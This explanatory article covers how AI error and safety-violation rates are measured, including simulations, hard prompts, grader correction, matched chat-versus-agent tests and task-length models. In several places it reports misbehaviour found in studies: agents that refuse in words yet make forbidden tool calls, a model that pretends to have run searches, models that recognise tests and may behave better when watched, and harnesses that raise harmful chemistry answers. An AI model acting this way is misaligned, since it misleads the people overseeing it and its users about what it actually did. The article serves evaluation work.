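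To test the simulation's accuracy, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the result with what the model had originally done. The median error across categories was a factor of 1.2 in either direction, which for a rate of 8.6 means a range of about 7 to 10. The larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories. The check also doesn't account for changes in what people ask between the sampling and the release.

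Estimates in different system cards can differ largely because of how they were measured. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns broke the harassment policy. Three months later, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. OpenAI had changed its simulation substantially in between and warns against comparing the two sets of estimates. The July simulation ran both models through the same process and found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop must come from the change in method.

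The method's record is good but not outstanding. Over 60 pairs of category and model release, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. They also compared the simulation with a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes that each rate stays where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It did better when rates changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. Its largest error was for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. For an organization with a stable workload, then, last month's measured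 rate is a decent forecast for next month, and a simulation is worth running mainly when the organization changes models.

The exclusions limit who can use the figures. The GPT-5.6 simulation covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it omits conversations with images or other media. For the paper, Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, and conversations with file attachments. They excluded all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, so a shop that reaches the model this way is not in the sample. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat or decline to share their data, in which case the true rate is higher. But the forecast covers what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act, so users should see fewer violations than it implies.

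Anyone with a log of real conversations can use the same procedure. Outsiders without one can try WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' estimates from WildChat differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for their estimates from recent private data. OpenAI also simulates coding work, which requires imitating the tools' responses as well.

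### What hard prompts measure

The same cards contain a second set of results on disallowed content, from a benchmark of difficult conversations. OpenAI built it around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues give both kinds of figure:

| Disallowed content, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary turns | Hard prompts | Hard rate ÷ ordinary rate |
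|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.063% | 21.0% | 331 |
| Hate | 0.039% | 5.7% | 146 |
| Sexual content | 0.110% | 6.7% | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.011% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.005% | 0.0% | 0 |

In ordinary use, about one reply in 1,600 is harassing, compared with one in five on the hard prompts. No fixed factor converts the hard-prompt rate into an ordinary-use rate, because the ratio between them ranges from zero to 331. In the last two rows, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt but still produced violations in ordinary use.

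Hard prompts are also a poor guide to whether rates in ordinary use are rising or falling. Among 13 cases in which a rate in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 and the hard prompts in 7, about as well as chance. The simulation was badly wrong about sexual content, which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when both methods had predicted a fall.

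One reason is selection. If a developer collects requests on which the old model failed, the old model will necessarily do badly on them, and a new model can look better merely by failing on different ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the GPT-6 Astra card for a set of adversarial prompts that attackers had designed to break earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the improvement is probably real, but its size still depends on how the prompts were selected.

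Models can also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test they tried. The conventional tests included coding and mathematics problems as well as safety tests, and many had an obvious exam format. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good score, and replayed conversations largely avoid this problem.

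Random samples tend to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. To find such failures, an assessor has to use hard prompts, and should report the result as evidence that the failure can happen, without giving a rate. A refusal rate covers only harmful requests, so it cannot be compared with a rate for all traffic.

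### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When violations are rare, even an excellent grader will mostly raise false alarms. Two numbers describe its quality. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean replies that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true violation rate is 0.05%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among 100,000 replies, the grader would correctly flag 45 of the 50 violations, but it would also flag about 100 of the 99,950 clean replies. The reported rate would therefore be about 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flagged replies would be actual violations.

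Someone who knows both numbers can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives 0.00045 ÷ 0.899, or 0.05% again. The answer is very sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were 99.87% instead of 99.9%, the same reported rate of 0.145% would imply a true rate of 0.017%, a third as much. To tell those two specificities apart, people would have to check tens of thousands of clean replies by hand.

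Reading only the flagged replies takes much less work. A person checks all 145 and confirms that 45 are bad. Dividing 45 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9, to allow for the bad replies it missed, gives an estimate of 50. This calculation does not use the specificity. The sensitivity has to be measured on replies known to be bad. A hard set is a good source of these, provided the grader catches about the same share of the subtler violations in ordinary use.

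Reading the flagged replies also reveals mistakes that no formula would catch. OpenAI recorded 13.2% of GPT-5.5's replies to its hard prompts about hate as unsafe, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. It investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

False alarms also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate in the example doubled to 0.1%, the reported rate would rise by only 31%, from 0.145% to 0.19%. An assessor who compares two models on uncorrected rates will therefore tend to underestimate how much they differ.

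OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours. The published harassment rate is 8.6 per 100,000, so even if every flag were a false alarm, specificity on that sample would be above 99.99%. The rate does not show how many of the flags are correct.

When errors are common, missed errors distort the measured rate more than false alarms do. With the example grader, a true rate of 4.8% would be measured as 4.4%, and nearly all of that shortfall comes from missed errors. A shop that measures wrong refund drafts should therefore worry more about missed errors, whereas false alarms are the main concern for a developer measuring something rarer, such as harassment.

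### How many sessions a low rate takes

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, the measured rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 refund drafts granted money against the policy. That is a rate of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson formula, runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. A second chatbot with 40 bad drafts in 1,000 might therefore be no worse than the first.

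A sample without any failures is easy to overrate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent sessions all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Two hundred sessions were enough to estimate a median cost, but even with no failures they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure. If one of them fails, the upper limit rises to 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of sessions, or about 1.6 in 10,000. The assessor would then have to continue to about 47,000 sessions in total without a second failure. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the assessor needs about 33,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000.

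The rule assumes that sessions are independent and that the rate stays constant while they accumulate, but neither is quite true. Fifty sessions about the same faulty batch of kettles are closer to one test than to fifty. Rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more within the life of a single model than it differed between that model and the next, although updates to the system's instructions account for some of this variation. An interval covers only random sampling error, so the assessor should spread the sample over several weeks and also report each week separately.

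A shop with 1,000 refund sessions a month would need two and a half years to collect 30,000, and the provider would have replaced the model long before then. In a month or two, the shop can get a good enough estimate of how often its drafts are wrong. For errors as rare as 1 in 10,000, it has to rely on the developer's figures, with their exclusions, or pool its records with other firms that use the same model for similar work.

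## Testing the same request in chat and in an agent

Chat and agent error rates usually come from different requests, so the gap between them reflects both the effect of the tools and the difference in requests. A matched test removes the difference in requests by giving the same model the same request twice, once as plain chat and once as an agent with tools. Five studies from 2026 use this design, or something close to it, on harmful requests, which the model should refuse. Harmful requests suit the method because a refusal is fairly easy to recognise and an assessor can define the forbidden actions in advance.

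### How to run the test

Suppose somebody asks the online shop to pay the refund on another customer's order to a new bank card. The assessor would test this request in five steps:

1. Fix the model and the request. Use the same model version and settings both times, and the same message word for word. An agent can look up the order and the refund policy, so paste both into the chat version.
2. Vary only the tools. If the agent needs extra instructions to work, add a third version with those instructions but no tools, to see how much the instructions change by themselves.
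3. Score words and actions separately. A person or a grading model decides whether the reply refuses. A program checks the log of tool calls against a list of forbidden actions, such as a payment to a card that is not on the order.
4. Include harmless controls. Give each harmful request a harmless counterpart, such as the genuine refund for the kettle. If the program reports a forbidden action there, it has probably raised a false alarm. If the agent does nothing, it may be avoiding its tools altogether.
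5. Repeat the runs. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so run each version several times. The differences between repeated chat runs show how often the verdict changes without any tools.

Scoring words and actions separately gives four possible outcomes for each agent run:

| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in words | The model declines and does nothing wrong | The reply declines, but the payment goes out |
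| No refusal in words | A question, a vague answer, a harmless action or harmful text | The model does what the user asked |

Since every request appears in both versions, the assessor can count the changes in each direction. Suppose that out of 200 harmful requests, the model refuses 12 only in chat and 4 only as an agent. The refusal rate is then (12 − 4) ÷ 200, or 4 percentage points, lower as an agent. The assessor can use McNemar's test to check whether the 12-to-4 split could be due to chance, leaving out the 184 requests that had the same outcome both times. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so 200 requests are not quite enough to establish a change of this size.

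The assessor should also decide in advance how to combine the results of repeated trials. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sampled three answers to each request. In one comparison, building the model into an agent lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 26.7% to 22.7%, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three tries rose from 36% to 40%. The average better predicts how often a single attempt will produce a harmful answer, while the share with at least one is closer to what a persistent user would get.

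### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model mock tools in six fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure), with seven harmful scenarios and two harmless ones per field. They also varied the wording of the request, whether forbidden tool calls were blocked, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction placed before the user's message. Running every combination three times produced 17,420 usable results and cost about $120 in model fees.

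Scoring followed fixed rules. In four fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. In the other two, scoring also depended on what data the model had requested. To score the model's words, a program searched its final message for refusal phrases.

The study takes the agent's text and its tool calls from the same run, so the results show whether an assessor can trust a refusal in an agent's closing message. The study has no plain-chat version, although some later work describes it as if it had one, so the results do not show what difference tools make compared with chat.

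An assessor often can't conclude from a model's refusal in words that it made no forbidden call. Even when the system prompt instructed the model to check that each action was authorised, models refused in words but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs. These were about 5% of the harmful runs under this prompt, and they included runs from all six models. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, this share reached 79% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

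Some of these cases are less alarming than others. The program scored the last message, which came after all the tool calls, so a model that looked up a confidential record and then declined to pass it on counts the same as one that refused and acted anyway. The late refusal may prevent most of the harm if the tool only reads data inside the firm, but not if the tool has already made a payment.

The overall safety scores need even more careful interpretation. Under the neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of those runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 24% of Claude's were free of forbidden ones, compared with 11% to 15% for the others. These figures are so low partly because the scoring rules counted any call to most of the sensitive tools as forbidden.

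Making no tool call is often the right response to a harmful request, so Claude's 80% is a real result, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the harm or rarely uses tools anyway. This can make safety scores misleading. DeepSeek's, for example, rose from 21% to 50% when the system prompt encouraged tool use, mostly because the share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with a call, the score rose only from 14% to 22%.

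The harmless scenarios helped to check the rules, which raised false alarms in 3.8% of harmless runs overall, in none of Claude's 648 and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's unsafe rate is therefore probably somewhat too high, but false alarms can't explain most of the forbidden calls.

### How the metric decides the result

For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 384 harmful and 384 harmless requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: plain chat, an agent with tools, and an agent with tools and a more insistent user. They ran every version on five open models. They checked the tool calls with twenty fixed rules, which raised false alarms on 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs, depending on the model.

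Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of chat refusals that do not carry over to the model's actions:

conditioned divergence = harmful requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools ÷ harmful requests refused in chat

It ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen3 with the ordinary tool prompts, and from 10% to 66% with the insistent user.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them. The table below uses these counts to split each model's unsafe calls by how the model responded to the same request in chat.

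| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 54% | 150 of 289 (52%) | 59 of 95 (62%) |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% | 48 of 167 (29%) | 88 of 217 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 29% | 67 of 292 (23%) | 44 of 92 (48%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 32 of 243 (13%) | 34 of 141 (24%) |
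| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 25 of 256 (10%) | 18 of 128 (14%) |

The same runs support two conflicting readings, and neither is right as it stands. Comparing only the first two percentages in each row suggests that tools make three of the five models safer. Command R, for example, failed to refuse 33% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11% with tools. Judged by conditioned divergence, however, all five models get worse with tools.

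The first reading is flawed because non-refusal and an unsafe call are different outcomes. A chat reply that doesn't refuse may give a wrongdoer useful help, or it may be vague, wrong or a request for more detail. An agent that makes no unsafe call may have refused, but it may also have written harmful text without using its tools. The 33% and 11% figures therefore measure different events. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna's explicit refusals fell from 46% to 9% when they built it into an agent. Counting refusals would have made the agent look far more dangerous than the model alone, but the average rate of harmful answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

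Command R looks safe because it rarely acts. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. A refund agent built on such a model would issue few wrong refunds partly because it would issue few refunds at all. A matched test should therefore report the call rate on harmless requests next to the unsafe-call rate.

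Conditioned divergence has the opposite bias. It counts only changes for the worse, so it can never fall below zero. Random variation alone can raise it. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time in chat, a second chat run will fail to refuse it 10% of the time, even with no tools involved.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful requests that came with an image, both with and without access to tools. On one of their three sets of requests, Kimi K2.5 refused 236 only without tools and 192 only with them. Those 236 were about 21% of the requests it refused without tools, but its overall failure rate rose by only about 2 points because the 192 new refusals offset most of the loss.

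Conditioned divergence is still useful because it shows how far an assessor can rely on a chat test to clear an agent, which the net change can't show. In Gupta and colleagues' data, all five models made unsafe calls less often on the requests they had refused in chat than on the others, so a refusal in chat is a good sign. But the refused requests still accounted for between 35% and 72% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. A team that tested only in chat, and investigated only the requests that the model failed to refuse, would have missed all of these calls.

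The Llama row is less certain than the others. In follow-up experiments on a subset of the same prompts, Gupta and colleagues found that the unmodified model made unsafe calls on 45% to 61% of requests, compared with 29% in the main results. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the higher figures are right, Llama's rate is much closer to Qwen3's.

### How large the effect is

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fall in refusals, from 58% in a chat format to 3% in an agent format. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, received the same harmful requests in both formats. The agent format included a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools.

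Takehi and colleagues found a much smaller effect with larger and newer models. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on nearly 8,000 image-request pairs. The tools could zoom into the image, label its contents, read text in it and run code. With these tools, failures to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 points, from 32.3% to 38.0%. The increase ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. The tools mostly inspect an image, and the graders judged only the final answer, so the result shows that tools can also weaken refusals in written answers, but it does not measure how often models take harmful actions.

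Lee and colleagues' study of science agents shows how much the harness affects the results. The researchers put four OpenAI models into five published harnesses for chemistry and biology and sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in three tries, with no attempt to bypass the model's refusals.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
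|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

The harness raised the rate in ten of the twenty comparisons, left it unchanged in six and lowered it in four. Each of the four drops was 2 percentage points, or one request out of 50, so they are weak evidence that a harness can make a model safer. Larger drops, of up to 20 points, occurred only when the researchers used adversarial techniques, and the same techniques produced increases of up to 58 points.

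DrugAgent is also an outlier in how much it reduced performance. With GPT-5.2, it cut the score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 28%. A harness can evidently make a model both less capable and more likely to give harmful answers. The grading models scored whether answers advanced the harmful request, but no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked.

A shop can't use a figure from any of these studies as the risk its own agent adds over chat. GPT-5.2 went from 2% in chat to between 2% and 72% in an agent, depending on the harness. The system prompt matters almost as much. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of harmful runs with a prompt that encouraged tool use and in 73% with an instruction to check authorisation first. Much of that gain came from runs in which the model made no calls, so the shop would also have to check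 that a cautious prompt doesn't stop the agent from paying genuine refunds.

### Why tools might weaken refusals

Two of the research teams examined the models' internal activity. Earlier work had found a pattern in this activity that tends to be stronger when the model is about to refuse. Pan and colleagues measured how well this signal separates harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.93 in chat. It fell to 0.89 when the prompt included the role description and the instructions for using tools, and to 0.74 when the list of tools was added. A chat prompt padded to the same length scored 0.92, so length alone can't explain the fall.

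The format of the list seems to matter more than its content. Developers usually describe tools in a structured code format. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, the score recovered to 0.89. They suggest that training has taught models to associate the code format with taking action. They therefore tested a safeguard in which the model judges the request with plain-text descriptions before it receives the real tools. Across four models, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate for harmful agent tasks from 24% to 71%. A version that kept the code format averaged only 45%, although it did better than the plain-text version with GPT-5.4 mini (66% against 57%).

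Gupta and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, mostly by preventing the call rather than making it safe. In the fifth, Gemma, it reversed 90%, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. The weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation for the unsafe calls.

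Takehi and colleagues propose that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results that follow it. Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls, but a model that complies will naturally make more calls than one that refuses. A better test used a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rate was 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one, which suggests that using a tool matters more than the information it returns. Repeating the original request just before the final answer cut failures by 7.6%.

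### Do the tests isolate the tools?

A matched test should change only the tools, but most of these tests changed other things too. Gupta and colleagues' agent prompts name specific tools, while their chat prompts do not, so some of the gap from 10% to 52% may come from the wording. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools.

Other results make it unlikely that wording explains the effect in general. Cartagena and Teixeira named the tool in half of their requests and described only the goal in the other half. This made a detectable difference for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, where it was 10 points. Takehi and colleagues tested five commercial models with a short and a long prompt, each with and without tools. Tools raised failures by 3.8 points with the short prompt and 4.2 points with the long one, while the prompt style changed them by at most 0.5 points.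 However, even the short agent prompt told the model to use its tools, so this test doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them.

In the adversarial part of Lee and colleagues' study, the Biomni harness raised GPT-5.5's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 56%. With Biomni's tools disabled, the rate was 60%, so the rest of the harness, such as its instructions and repeated calls to the model, must account for most of the rise.

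Developers repairing an agent need to know which part is responsible for a problem, but an organization deciding whether to use the agent can compare the whole package of model, instructions, tools and harness with the chatbot its staff use now. For that decision, the difference in wording between the chat and agent prompts is a flaw only if the real agent would receive different instructions from the ones in the test.

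### Do the results apply to current models?

The largest effects come from small or old models. Gupta and colleagues used open models from 2025 or earlier, and the fall in refusals from 58% to 3% comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found that the same model refused 5% of a separate set of harmful agent tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40% and GPT-5.4 mini 39%. They give no chat figure for those tasks, so the size of any fall is unknown, but the refusal rates of Gemini and GPT had clearly not fallen as sharply.

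In Lee and colleagues' table, the largest rise shrinks from 70 points for GPT-5.2 to 46, 18 and then zero for GPT-6 Luna. This may reflect better safety training, but it may also reflect a change of model type, because the two Luna models are cheaper variants and the two older models are not. Under the adaptive form of attack, GPT-6 Luna's rate of harmful answers still rose from 2% for the model alone to between 8% and 30% in the five harnesses, so the zero does not mean that the model is safe in every agent.

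None of the five studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence justifies running a matched test on models of that generation before deployment, but it is not enough to predict the result.

### Mock tools and real systems

Mock tools probably exaggerate the harm from a single forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned all their data to any caller, with no login or permission check. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without carrying them out. In some of their published examples, the user gave no patient or client number and the model made one up, such as 12345. A real database would probably have returned an error, or possibly a stranger's record.

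Access controls limit the damage more than they change the model's behaviour. In a third of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, software blocked forbidden calls before they took effect. The models attempted these calls about as often as they did without blocking, though the sample was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 percentage points. Under the neutral system prompt, blocking made personal data from a forbidden call appear in the reply 6 to 31 points less often, depending on the model. For the shop, a payment system that rejects any card not on the order would make most attempts at the invented fraud harmless, even if the agent kept making them.

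In other respects, the mock tests are too easy. In both studies, the user sends only one message, so neither tests whether repeated pressure over a long conversation would change the model's response. Gupta and colleagues stop at the first response and miss anything that might go wrong later in a run. Both sets of rules check each call separately, so they would pass a series of individually permitted lookups that together reveal something confidential. The shop can test under more realistic conditions by using a copy of its own order system with invented customers and the same permissions.

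### How much rare requests matter

Since these rates apply only to harmful requests, an assessor who wants to know how often such failures would occur in ordinary use has to multiply them by the share of requests that are harmful:

unsafe calls per request = share of harmful requests × unsafe-call rate on harmful requests

Suppose the shop's agent handles 40,000 requests a year, and 20 of them are attempts at fraud. The agent would make about six unsafe calls at Llama's rate of 29%, or about two at Command R's rate of 11%. If it also mishandled 0.1% of the honest requests, it would make about 40 more mistakes. Failures on harmless tasks can therefore outnumber the failures that a matched test of refusals detects.

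The five studies do not measure how common harmful requests are in real use. OpenAI's figures for disallowed content in ChatGPT don't either, because they count bad replies rather than bad requests. The shop would have to estimate the share of harmful requests from its own records of attempted fraud, and that estimate could change quickly once people learned that the agent was easy to fool.

People who want to misuse an agent also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 69%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, but a low success rate per request is little protection against someone who can keep asking. For deliberate misuse, the shop should estimate how many people will try and how many attempts each will get. It can reduce the number of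 attempts by passing an account to a clerk after the first refusal.

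## Measuring how often agent runs go wrong

Most requests to a refund agent are honest, so most of its mistakes will happen in ordinary work, such as paying a genuine refund twice. To compare those mistakes with the errors in a clerk's chat sessions, the assessor needs a failure rate per run. Published rates often cover only part of a run, such as a single step or the last turn of a task, so the assessor has to convert them first.

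### From steps to runs

If every step of a run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the share of n-step runs with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step independently has a 0.07% chance of failure, about 0.42% of six-step runs and 2.8% of forty-step runs contain a failure. The share is lower when failures cluster in the same runs, as it is in chat. If every run that goes wrong does so at every step, only 0.07% of runs contain a failure. The share of forty-step runs with a failure could therefore be anywhere between 0.07% and 2.8%, and the rate per step cannot narrow that range.

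The average number of failures in a failed run can narrow it:

share of runs with a failure = n × p ÷ average number of failures per failed run

If 0.07% of steps fail, a 40-step run has 0.028 failures on average. If each failed run contains four failures, 0.7% of runs fail. The assessor can only calculate the share of runs that fail from logs that record which run each step belongs to.

Only one of the five tool calls in the kettle refund pays out money. If 0.07% of all calls are wrong payments and a fifth of all calls are payments, then 0.35% of payments are wrong. With one payment per refund, 0.35% of refunds are wrong too. An agent may also repair a mistake before the run ends, for instance by repeating a failed lookup, so the share of runs that contain an error is higher than the share that end badly.

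### Does the failure rate follow from the length of the task?

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t ÷ T₅₀)

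where T₅₀ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks. The reasoning is the same as for steps and runs. A long task is a chain of subtasks, and one failed subtask ruins the whole.

An assessor can check the task lengths that the model predicts for different success rates. For 80% success, the predicted length is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times T₅₀, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For 99% success, it is about one-seventieth of T₅₀.

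The data come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent six times on every task in a set of software problems, then fits a curve of success against task length, measured as the time skilled people need to do the task. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

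| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks. The 80% figure for GPT-5 is from a forum post by tdko. The last row uses a newer set of tasks and dates from February 2026, shortly before METR corrected a fitting mistake that affected its measurements. Ord's model predicts a ratio of 0.32 in every row. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes.

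Part of this gap could be noise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that interval and the 80% horizon were unchanged, the ratio would be 0.25. But all four ratios fall short.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton added one parameter, k, which lets the chance of failure change during a task:

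S(t) = 2^(−(t ÷ T₅₀)^k)

A k of 1 gives the original model, and a lower k means that the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k clearly below 1, usually around 0.6. A k of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is much closer to the ratios in the table, though still too high for the two Claude Opus models.

Ord pointed out in his original essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the agent didn't become more careful, because runs on hard tasks fail early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones. METR's data support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

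OpenAI's records of its own research work allow another check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, and 35% of tasks twice as long. For the longer tasks, a constant failure rate would predict 21% (0.46 squared), and a declining rate with k = 0.6 would predict 31%. In March, agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which the constant rate would predict 5% and the declining rate 11%. The declining rate fits better both times, although the longer tasks may also involve different kinds of work.

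The choice of statistical model matters most for short tasks, which make up most of the shop's work. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a refund takes a clerk five minutes. A constant failure rate predicts that the agent fails on 1.2% of refunds, while a k of 0.6 predicts that it fails on 5.9%. Very high success rates are even harder to predict. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20.

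The horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) found that switching to its newer set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, though the models had not changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that stretched all the human times by the same factor would leave the ratios in the table unchanged. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Within that range, human time is therefore a poor measure of how likely an agent is to fail.

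Horizons from tests may also overstate what agents can do at work, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI's 46% implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours on real research tasks, far below the 14.5 hours in the table. Different models and a stricter standard of success explain some of the difference. The type of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models.

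*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, addresses some of these problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A refund dispute also needs judgement, and nobody has measured a time horizon for one. The shop should use these time-horizon models only to plan the size of its test, and then count failures on its own requests.

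### Failure rates in real coding work

The largest published counts from ordinary agent work come from OpenAI, whose staff use coding agents every day. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a language model had monitored tens of millions of these agents' runs over five months, checking both their actions and their written reasoning. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most about one per 10,000 runs, and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower.

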